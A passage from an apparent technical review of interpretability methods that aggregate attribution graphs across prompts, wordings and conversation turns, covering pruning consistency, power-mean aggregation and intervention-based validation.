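Not all newer methods that combine attribution graphs average over prompts. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the graph for one prompt with several different settings and keeps only the edges that remain every time. Parekh tested this on 20 prompts by replacing the activations of the remaining features with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output 57 percent as far towards the other answer as replacing every feature kept under at least one setting. Replacing the same number of random features moved it 20 percent as far. This is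 evidence that the selected features matter on those prompts, but an edge kept under every setting could still matter for only one prompt.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines scores from different wordings of the same fact. Words move around when someone rephrases a sentence, so the method first adds up each feature's scores over all positions. It then discards any feature that moves up for some wordings and down for others, and combines the remaining scores $\Phi(p)$ from $m$ wordings in a power mean:

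$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\Phi(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings, while another scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With $\rho = 1/2$, the first feature's average is 1 and the second's is 0.25, and with $\rho = 2$, they are 1 and 2. Reporting the averages for both values of $\rho$ shows whether a feature matters consistently or only occasionally. Discarding features with mixed signs is riskier, since it would remove the attention head that helps with "Mary and John" and hurts with "John and Mary".

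*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which studies the connections between whole turns of a conversation, reports the largest set of interventions. It made 36,000 interventions across 300 conversations and three kinds of features, each time changing a source feature and measuring the effect on a target feature. The edges predicted the direction of the effect almost every time, and at least 95 percent of the time in every graph. However, the paper tested only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, and each graph still describes a single conversation.

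Testing an averaged connection would mean computing it on one set of prompts and intervening on another, as Rai and colleagues did with whole circuits. The test should also include positions where the target is inactive. In the example with games, removing the "not a game" feature at the fourth position would switch the target on, while removing the tax feature at the third would change nothing.
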